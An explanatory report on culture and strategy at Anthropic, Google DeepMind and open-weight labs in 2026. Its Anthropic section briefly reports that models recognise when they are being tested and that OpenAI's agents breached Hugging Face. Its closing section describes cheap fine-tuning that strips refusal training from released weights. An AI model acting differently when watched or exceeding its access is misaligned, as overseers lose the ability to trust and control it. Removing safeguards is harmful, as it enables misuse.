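Jacob Coxon, a capability researcher on Anthropic's pretraining team, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving the company. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He meant recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful successors with less and less human involvement. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and thought both were more focused on beating each other than on acting responsibly.

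Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up money to speak. He still held shares in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI too, so they are a poor explanation for what he said. The bigger limitation is that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had not seen the company compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected it to, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said models now routinely recognise when somebody is testing them, which makes it harder to know how they would behave otherwise.

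*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that several colleagues still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his concerns. They included the head of its alignment work, who admitted that the company had no clear solution for aligning such systems, according to a machine-written summary in OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). Anthropic had already said in its 2023 statement that no one knew how to train very powerful AI to behave reliably well.

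Coxon accepts that powerful AI is coming soon, but he denies that a laboratory can remain careful while it races for the lead. If he is right, the race to the top has no careful leader for others to copy. His own experience at Anthropic provides little direct support for this forecast. It is still reasonable, because the pressure he describes grows as the models improve, and Amodei agrees that commercial competition pushes companies towards lower standards.

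Amodei's first answer was poor. When the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked him whether he really believed that AI could kill everyone, he said that Coxon had not mainly been expressing concern about Anthropic. Coxon disowned this account almost at once, according to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), by Nate Soares, a critic of the race to superintelligence. The essay Amodei published later in September was a better answer because it conceded much more. He wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. His reasons were that AI itself had been speeding up AI progress since the summer and that OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face. Coxon's resignation may have hastened the essay, but Amodei had enough reason to write it anyway.

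### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, trained models to operate computers, and rose to lead a research infrastructure team. He resigned about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), dated 26 November and updated on 1 December. He thinks the founders were sincere and that Amodei cares deeply about the world, but he worries about what their belief does to an organisation over time.

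If employees think Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. Any precaution that might lose Anthropic its lead then needs a very strong justification. Zarkesh thinks this explains how the company's strategy changed. At first it was unsure whether to do capability research. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. It also dropped an earlier commitment to pause under certain conditions.

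The same belief affects how employees see other companies. Anthropic justifies its leading position largely by saying that it does not trust anyone else to hold it. The better its rivals behave, the weaker that justification becomes, so the company has a reason to keep thinking badly of them, and its employees are likely to see their safety measures as insincere. Zarkesh also applies this to individuals, arguing that people who have built their identity around doing good find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work might be harmful.

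His main example is OpenAI's decision in November to publish its models' pretraining losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Laboratories normally guard these figures, and OpenAI released its own without any promise that competitors would do the same. Zarkesh saw this as a real offer to cooperate on a shared way of setting the pace, and objected that Amodei's essay gave it only one sentence, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026). Zarkesh himself grants that OpenAI may favour a limit based on loss because it would do well under one, and that loss is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can cause, so some suspicion is reasonable. But nearly every proposal for slowing down will suit one company more than another, and if Anthropic rejects proposals for that reason, the companies will never agree on one.

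Zarkesh disputes two parts of Anthropic's argument. Powerful AI may be coming whoever builds it, but he thinks Anthropic has made it come sooner by advancing the frontier itself, pushing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI, and giving Chinese developers better models to imitate. He also doubts that competitors will follow the example of a company that treats them as enemies. He does not estimate how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of Anthropic, and this would be hard to do because Google and OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to hurry anyway. His second objection is more damaging, because the race to the top depends on persuasion as well as market pressure, and he spent months talking to people at the companies Anthropic wants to persuade.

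### Anthropic's reply

In his November essay, Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in managing this tension over six years but thinks its record supports the strategy. He also rejects the idea that the race to the top means hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Zarkesh complains, though, that employees came to reason in much that way, whatever the official strategy.

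The most persuasive part of Amodei's reply is a list of decisions that put the company at a disadvantage. His October answer to Calvin cited Anthropic's support for SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, at a time when regulation was unpopular. In the November essay he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident had forced the delay. Amodei points out that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the delay shows that Anthropic is sometimes willing to risk falling behind. Zarkesh credits the company for the decision.

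Evidence that others copy Anthropic is harder to interpret. Soon after Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators, the White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. The race to the top could explain this, but so could the Hugging Face breach, which had given every company and the government a reason to want outside scrutiny.

Critics outside the company go further than Coxon or Zarkesh. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, rejects Amodei's view that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States negotiates a joint slowdown with China, because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years. For Lifland, the arrival of powerful AI depends on choices that governments and companies can still change. Soares is unsure whether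 it is right to build a dangerous technology because one would do it more safely than others, but he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Calling for legislation and delaying a training run are steps in that direction, though Soares would clearly want much more.

None of these objections seriously weakens the claim that safety researchers need capable models. They mostly concern whether Anthropic should build leading models, and its case for doing so is considerably weaker.

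### Agreement about danger and disagreement about the company

Shared belief seems to make Anthropic's staff more candid about the dangers of AI. A researcher who says at work that the technology might kill everyone is echoing the chief executive, Amodei, who in a 2022 memo put the chance that AGI would destroy humanity or permanently stunt it at 20 to 30 per cent. Coxon's colleagues could support him in public without contradicting their employer's view of the risk. Researchers with rare skills are also hard to replace, so their candour may come partly from their bargaining power, which Curi also found at OpenAI.

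The evidence is less encouraging on whether Anthropic itself should lead. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the company and described a belief at the core of its culture that Anthropic and Amodei know what is best for the world. One former employee summed up the attitude as "it's responsible to acquire more power", because Anthropic would use it responsibly. Coxon, who otherwise shared the company's fears, said it sometimes seemed excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China. Zarkesh used to call the culture a hive mind, and says he realized only after leaving how far his own reasoning had bent to fit his job.

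People who resign on principle also want to feel that they were right to leave. Zarkesh says that hundreds of conversations with outsiders strengthened the reservations that had led him to quit, as one would expect whether or not those reservations were sound. But three groups with different reasons to speak describe much the same blind spot, and the hiring process makes it likely. By selecting for belief in the mission in interviews, Anthropic will hire many people who worry about AI and few who think it should let somebody else lead.

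## Google DeepMind: long-term science inside a large company

Demis Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind to build AGI and then use it on scientific problems. They needed far more computing power than a start-up could afford, so they sold the company to Google, although Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had offered more. Hassabis said in an interview for Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026) that he knew the price was probably too low, but Google's computers would get him to AGI sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic have had to persuade investors to pay for each new model, whereas DeepMind had an owner with one of the most profitable businesses in the world. DeepMind's leaders start from that financial backing when they argue for their way of doing research.

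### The case for patient science

Hassabis told Fortune that belonging to Google meant "having the resources and the time" to work on deep scientific problems. Start-ups have to show investors a product and university groups have to win grants, but Google could pay for years of work that might never earn anything. On this view, products and science support each other. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was expensive to develop, and Google could give it away because other parts of the company made money.

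Researchers still have to choose problems that AI can solve. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) sets out three conditions. The problem should have too many possible answers to check one by one. It needs enough data, or a good enough simulator, for a model to learn which answers are plausible. It should also have a clear objective to optimise, such as winning a game or minimising a molecule's energy. Among the problems that qualify, Hassabis prefers what he calls root nodes, whose solutions open up whole branches of further research.

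Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, thinks its best-known results share one method. The board game Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned which moves were worth considering and searched only those. A typical protein could in principle fold into about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, and AlphaFold learned enough from known proteins to ignore nearly all of those shapes. Games were therefore a convenient place to develop techniques that later worked in biology.

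Hassabis expects the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots to form the core of any AGI. He also thinks AGI may need a few more inventions as important as deep reinforcement learning, the technique behind AlphaGo. A laboratory that only made its existing models bigger would be unlikely to find them, so he sees broad research as part of the race to AGI.

AlphaFold is good evidence for the public benefit, since more than three million researchers use it. It is much weaker evidence about the route to AGI, because it can do little besides predict protein shapes. AlphaGo is better evidence on that point, because all the leading laboratories now use reinforcement learning to train their language models, and DeepMind did more than anyone to show how powerful it is when combined with neural networks.

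### Brain and DeepMind before the merger

Google Brain's habits were nearly the opposite of DeepMind's. Jeff Dean gave Brain's researchers wide freedom to follow their own interests and publish the results. At DeepMind, Hassabis and his managers picked ambitious goals and assigned large teams to them. A former senior engineer told WIRED that Dean "let people do their thing", while DeepMind "felt like an army", as quoted in *Google*, from the newsletter 94040. Smith (2023) wrote in *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind* that DeepMind had operated largely independently of the rest of Google until recently.

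Brain's defenders think that its freedom produced its inventions. Modern Descartes' *Why did Google Brain exist?* lists projects that began as pure research and later made Google a lot of money, including better machine translation and the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The essay warns that an ordinary business manager in Dean's place would have put an end to such research. But The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California* points out that rivals turned the transformer into products before Google did. Nobody had the job of making sure that Google used what Brain invented.

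The contrast is real, but the comparison to an army is a little too simple. According to Cai in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, a Reuters report from August 2026, DeepMind had also encouraged its staff to pursue side projects.

### AlphaFold as a directed project

Hassabis had been interested in protein folding since his student days, and he put a small team on it in 2016, soon after the match with Lee Sedol. A protein starts as a chain of amino acids and folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists had wanted for fifty years to predict the shape from the chain, because measuring a single shape can take months or years.

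The field already had a public test called CASP, a contest held every two years in which research groups predict the shapes of proteins that experimenters have measured but not yet published. DeepMind entered in 2018 and came first, but its predictions were too rough for most biologists to rely on. The team, by then under John Jumper, abandoned much of the design and built a second version, which won in 2020 with typical errors of about the width of an atom. The paper on the first version had 19 authors and the paper on the second had 34, a rough indication of the team's growth, though both lists include senior managers and at least one outsider.

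DeepMind therefore took about four years to solve the problem, and nearly two more to publish predictions for almost all of the 200 million proteins known to science, in a free database built with the European Bioinformatics Institute. Few investors would have waited that long for something the company then gave away. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over thirty or forty years with very expensive equipment, so Google paid for the last stage of a much longer effort.

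Top-down direction worked well here because the problem met all of Hassabis's conditions. Everyone on the team knew what a better prediction was, so they could discard a winning design without arguing over the aim, and managers could tell from the CASP results whether the money was producing better predictions. The transformer would not have met these conditions, since nobody in 2016 could have named it as a target and assigned a team to it. Yet the second AlphaFold relied heavily on attention, the mechanism at the centre of the transformer. DeepMind's most successful directed project depended on an idea from colleagues who worked with less direction, and the record of the two laboratories doesn't show that either could have done without the other.

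### Gemini and the merger

ChatGPT's success in late 2022 made Google's leaders fear for the search business, and they declared a "code red". In April 2023 they merged Brain and DeepMind under Hassabis, and Dean gave up management to become chief scientist. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind. The timing surprised staff at both labs, including senior people who had thought any merger was months away.

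In a memo published by Google DeepMind (2023), Hassabis told staff that they needed to work faster and simplify how they made decisions. He gave a more basic reason in the Fortune interview, that even Google did not have enough computing power for two frontier models. Both laboratories would have to pool their people and chips in one programme, Gemini.

Over the next two years the laboratory moved closer to Google's products. In *Building for our AI future*, an April 2024 note to staff, Pichai credited the merger with speeding up Gemini. That October the team behind the Gemini chatbot app joined the laboratory. Google's *The AI opportunity* said the move would get user feedback to researchers faster and new models into the app sooner. In June 2025 Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's technology chief, also became Google's chief AI architect. Semafor reported that his task was to speed up the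 use of the laboratory's models in Google's products.

Hassabis thought his researchers had gained a lot from this. They could work together on a single model, release it to billions of people and learn from the response almost immediately. He was proud of what he called the laboratory's "shipping culture", and by November 2025 he could cite results, when Gemini 3 overtook its competitors and OpenAI declared a code red of its own. There is much less testimony from ordinary researchers about what they gained. Three people told Cai, though, that staff under some senior leaders had unusual freedom to do research unrelated to training Gemini.

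The losses are better documented, though only a handful of people describe them. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, interviewed three current DeepMind engineers and one former employee. One engineer had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said that constant emergencies burn people out. The engineer had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini team's area, whereas Google co-founder Sergey Brin was there working on the model. A Google spokesperson replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and also worked California hours. Another engineer said that many colleagues were upset about losing their separate identity. Four people out of thousands may not be typical, but their accounts of overwork and lost independence fit what Cai heard from other sources.

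Gemini was also much harder to direct than AlphaFold. It had to answer questions, write code, make pictures and serve many Google products, and no single score could show which of these mattered most. Two of Cai's sources said that coding got too little computing power because it was scarce and Gemini's many project leaders disagreed. One of Nolan's sources, an engineer, said Google made the mistake in the summer of 2025, when it was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. By August 2026, Google's models were roughly six months behind the best at coding.

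If the engineer is right, this is a serious problem for Hassabis's case. The search business paid for AlphaFold, whose scientists worked without interference for years. When AI threatened that business, the need to defend it influenced what the laboratory's researchers worked on.

### The change of August 2026

Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its June target and another in mid-July, and it was still in testing when Hassabis handed daily running of the laboratory to Kavukcuoglu on 5 August.

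In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis presented the change as a way to do two jobs better. As chair of the laboratory and Alphabet's chief scientist, Hassabis would have time to think about AGI and science, and he would continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini, frontier research, and the teams for the app and for software developers, with Hassabis as an adviser. Hassabis wrote that the laboratory's "unique culture" had served it very well.

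There is decent evidence that Hassabis wanted the change. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, cites two people familiar with his thinking who said nobody had forced him out. Hassabis had been handing Gemini over to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year because he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. When Albergotti interviewed him in June, he was uninterested in talking about Google's AI products, even the successful ones. On this account, Hassabis disliked his old job and was promoted to the one he had always wanted.

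Others saw a loss of control. Cai, who spoke to seven people with knowledge of Gemini's development, wrote that Google had been reducing DeepMind's independence since 2014 and that the change reduced it further. Kavukcuoglu had moved from London to California the year before, and some leaders in London then found they had less influence over Gemini. One source said he had Brin's support, and he was already the cloud division's main contact at DeepMind. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside*, a summary of Financial Times reporting, likewise describes power moving to California as Google tries to make more money from Gemini. The Next Web repeats a suspicion among people close to DeepMind that Kavukcuoglu had outmanoeuvred Hassabis, but calls it informed speculation.

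Google denied to Nolan that power was moving to California and said that the laboratory would keep its research autonomy, but its actions make this hard to accept in full. At a staff meeting on 6 August, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said that day-to-day work would stay the same but that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure. The laboratory no longer has its own chief executive, and a Google spokesperson confirmed to Cai that Kavukcuoglu has the final say on its major decisions.

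The two accounts differ mainly on what Hassabis wanted, but in both he had given up control of Gemini long before August. That change matters more for the laboratory's culture than how he felt about it, because he lost the same power whether he left willingly or after losing a fight. According to an earlier Reuters investigation that Cai mentions, Hassabis had sometimes used that power against Google's commercial plans, although his allies at Google denied that he neglected the business. As an adviser, he can argue for a long scientific project but can no longer order one.

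Kavukcuoglu has a research background. He joined DeepMind in its early days, started its deep learning team, led well-known work on speech and game-playing, and was an author of both AlphaFold papers. But since August, his public statements have mostly been about Gemini. On the day of his appointment, he promised to "double down" on Gemini, frontier research and products, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (Bonk, 2026). In September, *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent* (Montti, 2026) covered an interview with the laboratory's head about turning Gemini from a source of answers into a tool that carries out tasks.

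He gave a fuller account to the Financial Times in November, after Google had released four Gemini 4 models. *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026) reports that he still wants Google to be first to AGI and that people will keep overseeing the systems. He also described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the recent progress, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). Brin had been pushing resources towards this work for months. This research may be the quickest way to the scientific discoveries that Hassabis wants, but its immediate result is a better Gemini, and Kavukcuoglu's evidence of success was that the newest model had set records for daily use.

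### Where the science-first culture survives

Long-term science is probably most secure at Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis leads directly. The company grew out of AlphaFold and builds further models to predict how a possible drug will bind to a protein and what it will do there. Hassabis told Fortune that it had about 17 drug programmes under way, with Eli Lilly and Novartis as partners. New drugs usually take a decade or more and most fail, so the company has to be patient. It is also a separate business from Google DeepMind, with paying partners, and may have less reason than the AlphaFold team did to release its results freely.

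Pushmeet Kohli has led DeepMind's AI for Science unit. Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution* describes the unit's AlphaEvolve system, in which language models propose programs and an automated process keeps and varies the best ones. AlphaEvolve has improved on a 50-year-old method of multiplying matrices and found better ways to schedule work in data centres. Research like this has good prospects under Kavukcuoglu because, unlike a project such as AlphaFold when it began, it uses the same kind of model that Google sells and it saves the company money.

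The freedom that Brain's researchers once had now looks more fragile. Google DeepMind holds some papers back for six months, and Dean has left to start his own research company. Several leaders who had protected work unrelated to Gemini left at the same time, and Google did not immediately tell their teams what would happen to those projects. Jumper and two other AlphaFold veterans had already moved to Anthropic.

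Google can still afford long-term science. Albergotti reports that the company's revenue had grown by 24% to $120 billion in the results it published in July, although spending on data centres had made its free cash flow negative for the first time since 2004. Chips are scarcer than money, and Gemini and Google's cloud customers compete for the same supply. Senior people in the cloud division expect Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease their disputes with DeepMind over chips. Anyone at DeepMind who now wants to spend four years on a problem like protein folding will need chips from Kavukcuoglu, whose main job is to keep Gemini competitive.

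## Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral: publishing model weights

Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral have published the weights of strong models. Anyone who downloads a copy can keep using it whatever the company later decides. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on their own computers and sell access to the models.

These companies usually call such models "open source", a term that does not distinguish between three kinds of openness. A paper explains how researchers built a model, so a rival with enough chips can try the same method. Weights let people use and modify the finished model but reveal little about how it was made. Training data and code would let outsiders check what the model learned from and rebuild it, but large laboratories almost never release the data. Fortune (2025) noted that many people think Meta's Llama models fall short of the strict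 definition of open source for reasons like this.

### The case for releasing weights

Mark Zuckerberg's political argument in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* is that people are safest when many of them hold powerful AI and can check one another. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would win in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to business and computer security. He thinks the most dangerous course is for a few laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

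This is a good argument for wide access, but a company can provide that without publishing weights, as Meta does through its apps. Publishing weights also gives users independence, because those who run their own copy don't have to worry that the supplier will raise the price, withdraw the model or read what they type. *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, a post on Jeremy Daly's blog, objects that Zuckerberg offers a false choice between control by an elite and distribution by Meta, when governments could also require audits or make companies liable for harm.

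Supporters also expect outsiders to find faults that a company would miss. Zuckerberg compares open models with open-source software, which he says has proved more secure because more people look for weaknesses and everyone can upgrade to the fixed version. The comparison only partly works, because nobody can read weights the way programmers read source code, and people who have downloaded a faulty model can keep it. A stronger argument is that researchers who have the weights can examine a model's inner workings and retrain it in experiments without the developer's permission.

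DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, cares more about how openness benefits his staff. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said talented engineers get a great sense of accomplishment when others build on their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and thought it earned a company respect.

He also thought DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing. He expected rivals to match any secret method eventually, so he saw the company's lasting advantage as a team that had learned how to develop the next one. Zuckerberg made a similar argument in 2024, quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*. He expected competition to stay so intense that releasing any one model would not give away "a massive advantage" over the next best. Both men's companies were trying to catch up with OpenAI at the time, and a company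 with a lead of several months has more to lose by publishing.

### Meta's academic laboratory

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, joined Facebook in December 2013 as founding director of its AI research group, FAIR, according to Fortune. He kept his professorship at New York University and ran the group much like a university department. Researchers chose many of their own problems, published their results, and gave away tools such as PyTorch, which became the standard software for building neural networks. LeCun was free to pursue esoteric research there for more than a decade, Landymore writes in *Mark Zuckerberg's Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit*.

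FAIR researchers built the first Llama language model, which Meta released in February 2023. In July 2024, Zuckerberg argued in an open letter, *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, that openness would spread the benefits of AI and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also openly explained how it served Meta's interests. Meta did not sell access to models, so giving them away cost it no revenue, and he did not want the company to depend on a competitor's closed platform as it had depended on Apple's phones.

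Llama 4 damaged this arrangement. According to The Decoder, LeCun later told the Financial Times that the team had used different versions of the model for different benchmarks and that the "results were fudged a little bit". His account has other support, since the problem became public almost immediately after Meta released the model in April 2025. Zuckerberg was furious. In June he created Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI, and at the end of July he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to retreat from open source.

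LeCun now reported to Wang, who was nearly four decades younger. He said that Wang learned fast but had no experience of "how you practice research", according to Ngo (2026), in *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*. "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do," he told the Financial Times. He announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to found a company. He was not a neutral judge of Wang, because he had lost authority and was about to compete for researchers and investors. But he was clearly objecting to Meta's decision to put a manager with a single goal, superintelligence, above a scientist who had spent his career deciding for himself what to study.

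### What Meta publishes and withholds in 2026

Meta released the new division's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 without publishing its weights. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) describes a shift over the previous year towards models that Meta could own exclusively and charge people to use. In August, Zuckerberg promised to "resume releasing some open source models".

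| Model | Released in 2026 | Weights, as of mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | Withheld |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | Withheld |
| Muse Glimmer | August | Published at once, with a permissive licence |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | By August | Published on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, with a restrictive licence |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September | Withheld |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | Withheld |

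Muse Glimmer is small enough to run on a laptop. Meta made it by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger model, Muse Spark. Muse Spark Open is far bigger, with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. It fits on two high-end Apple desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

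Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, agrees that the model is the strongest open American one by some distance, but places it behind the best Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. It was also not Meta's best model. Meta had already released Muse Spark 1.3 and, three days earlier, had launched Muse Wonder, which Lambert ranks close to the leading closed models. Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, reports that Meta would not say whether it would ever publish the Wonder weights, though Wang told her, "We're still committed to open source."

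Lambert thinks the licence is the most likely thing to hold Muse Spark Open back. Anyone who builds a product with the model must display "Built with Muse" and accept Meta's acceptable use rules. A company whose total revenue exceeds $20 million a month needs a separate agreement. The terms also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether developers can safely train other models on them. This is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's essay, in which he defends distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

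Meta has also published software for adapting the model. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes support for further training on worked examples and by reinforcement learning. But Meta did not release the original model's training data or full training method. People began downloading the weights before Meta had provided the complete safety evaluation it promised.

### DeepSeek's freedom and its funding

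Few young companies start with as much money as DeepSeek did. Liang had grown rich from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer and already owned 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips. He explained in 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that he had set up a separate company for large models because they had no direct connection with finance. High-Flyer paid for everything, so DeepSeek could do research for years without having to show an investor a product.

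Liang said in 2024 that his researchers were mostly new graduates of leading universities, doctoral students near the end of their studies, and people who had graduated a few years earlier. Nobody on the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model had returned from overseas, though many Chinese competitors were trying to bring experts home from abroad. Staff could use the training chips without approval and enlist any interested colleague.

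V2's main invention, multi-head latent attention, began this way. A language model stores information about the text so far, which takes up a lot of memory. A young researcher who had been reviewing the history of attention designs thought of a way to compress this information. The company formed a team around the idea and spent months making it work. The finished design needed 5 to 13% of the usual memory. French-Owen described similar habits at OpenAI, where projects began with individuals and grew if others joined.

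Liang gave a fuller account in a four-hour meeting with investors, which OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* dates to 20 May 2026. Minutes of the meeting leaked in late July, and ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* goes through them. Liang said that DeepSeek tries to keep required tasks to half of a researcher's time. Researchers can spend the other half on whatever interests them, if there is computing power to spare. They seldom work overtime, because Liang believes that anxious people lack the idle curiosity that leads to good ideas. He protects researchers' time for their own interests by refusing projects unrelated to AGI, and in 2025 the company considered closing its consumer products.

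labindex.pages.dev's *DeepSeek Before V4*, an unsigned summary, adds that the research team of roughly 200 people has only two levels, Liang and everyone else, and that most staff go home between six and seven. Royle (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don’t do overtime*, likewise reports that there are no performance targets. The accounts agree, but much of the detail probably goes back to Liang, and he was speaking to investors when he gave the longest one. Researchers at DeepSeek rarely talk in public, so nobody outside can tell how free they feel, or who gets the chips when there aren't enough.

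The meeting itself was a sign of change, since Liang had said in 2024 that he had no plans to raise money in the short term. By July 2026 DeepSeek had completed its first outside funding round, worth more than 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion), according to Tencent Tech reporting cited in koutian.is-a.dev's *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (2026). Liang also discussed a possible stock-market listing. The dangers of AGI never came up during the four-hour meeting, which would be hard to imagine at Anthropic, where belief in those dangers is close to a condition of employment.

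### What the R1 paper disclosed

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use them for almost any purpose, and published a paper describing the method in unusual detail.

DeepSeek first trained a version of R1, called R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples from people. The model wrote a group of answers to each question, and simple rules scored them, for instance by checking the final number in a mathematics problem or running a program against tests. Each answer's advantage was (*r* − *m*) / *s*, where *r* is its score, *m* is the group's average score and *s* is the spread of the scores. Training then made answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Unlike earlier methods, this one did not need a second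 large model to estimate how good each answer was. R1-Zero's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so the team added a few thousand written examples and further rounds of training to produce R1. The paper also describes two approaches that failed. Companies seldom publish their failures, though doing so can save other researchers months.

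DeepSeek did not release the training data or the training code. Within days, the AI platform Hugging Face had started a public project called Open-R1 to reconstruct them. The first version of the paper gave no cost for the training. A later version, in the journal *Nature*, put it at about $294,000, not counting the base model, which had cost millions. None of this showed how much hardware DeepSeek owned. ChinaTalk quotes one analyst's guess of about 50,000 newer Nvidia chips, far more than the 10,000 older ones that the company acknowledged. Rivals could copy the method quite easily, but they could not tell how many failed experiments DeepSeek had run to develop it.

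### Qwen and Mistral

Alibaba has released many more models than DeepSeek, but it has kept some of the largest for paying customers. It offered its 2025 flagships, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, only through its own services. This approach suits its cloud computing business, since developers who start with a small free model may later rent Alibaba's machines to run a big one.

The Qwen team also has less freedom to pursue research out of curiosity than Liang describes at DeepSeek. Lin Junyang, who led the team at the time, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of computing power to the next generation of research, while his own team used most of its computing power to meet delivery demands. He left two months later. Qwen has to share its chips with customers and Alibaba's other divisions, much as Google DeepMind does at Google.

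Two of Mistral's founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, came from FAIR's Paris laboratory, where they had worked on the first Llama. Mistral released its first model in September 2023, after about three months of work by a very small team, and posted the weights as a download link with hardly any explanation. Five months later it sold its next flagship, Mistral Large, without publishing the weights. Liang's interviewer in 2024 already counted Mistral among the companies that had gone from open to closed.

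Mistral did not release the weights of its Medium 3 model in May 2025, but that December it published those of Mistral Large 3 under a permissive licence. Lambert noted that in October 2026 it announced the scores of Mistral Large 4 before releasing any weights. Many of Mistral's customers are European companies and public bodies that want to run AI on their own premises. They need a copy of the weights anyway, so Mistral gains less from keeping them secret than a company that sells only access to its models.

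### Weights that nobody can recall

The main objection to open release is that it is irreversible. Meta offered the first Llama only to approved researchers, but somebody posted the weights on a public forum about a week later, and Meta could not get them back.

A company that hosts its own model trains it to refuse dangerous requests, filters its inputs and outputs, watches for suspicious accounts, and can withdraw the model if these defences fail. A downloaded copy keeps only the refusal training, which its owner can undo with more training. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish showed in 2023 that they could remove nearly all the refusals of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because the model could not rely on the company's other defences, and its model card advises users to add safeguards. Someone who wants to misuse the model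 will ignore that advice, and can use the published training software to weaken its refusals.

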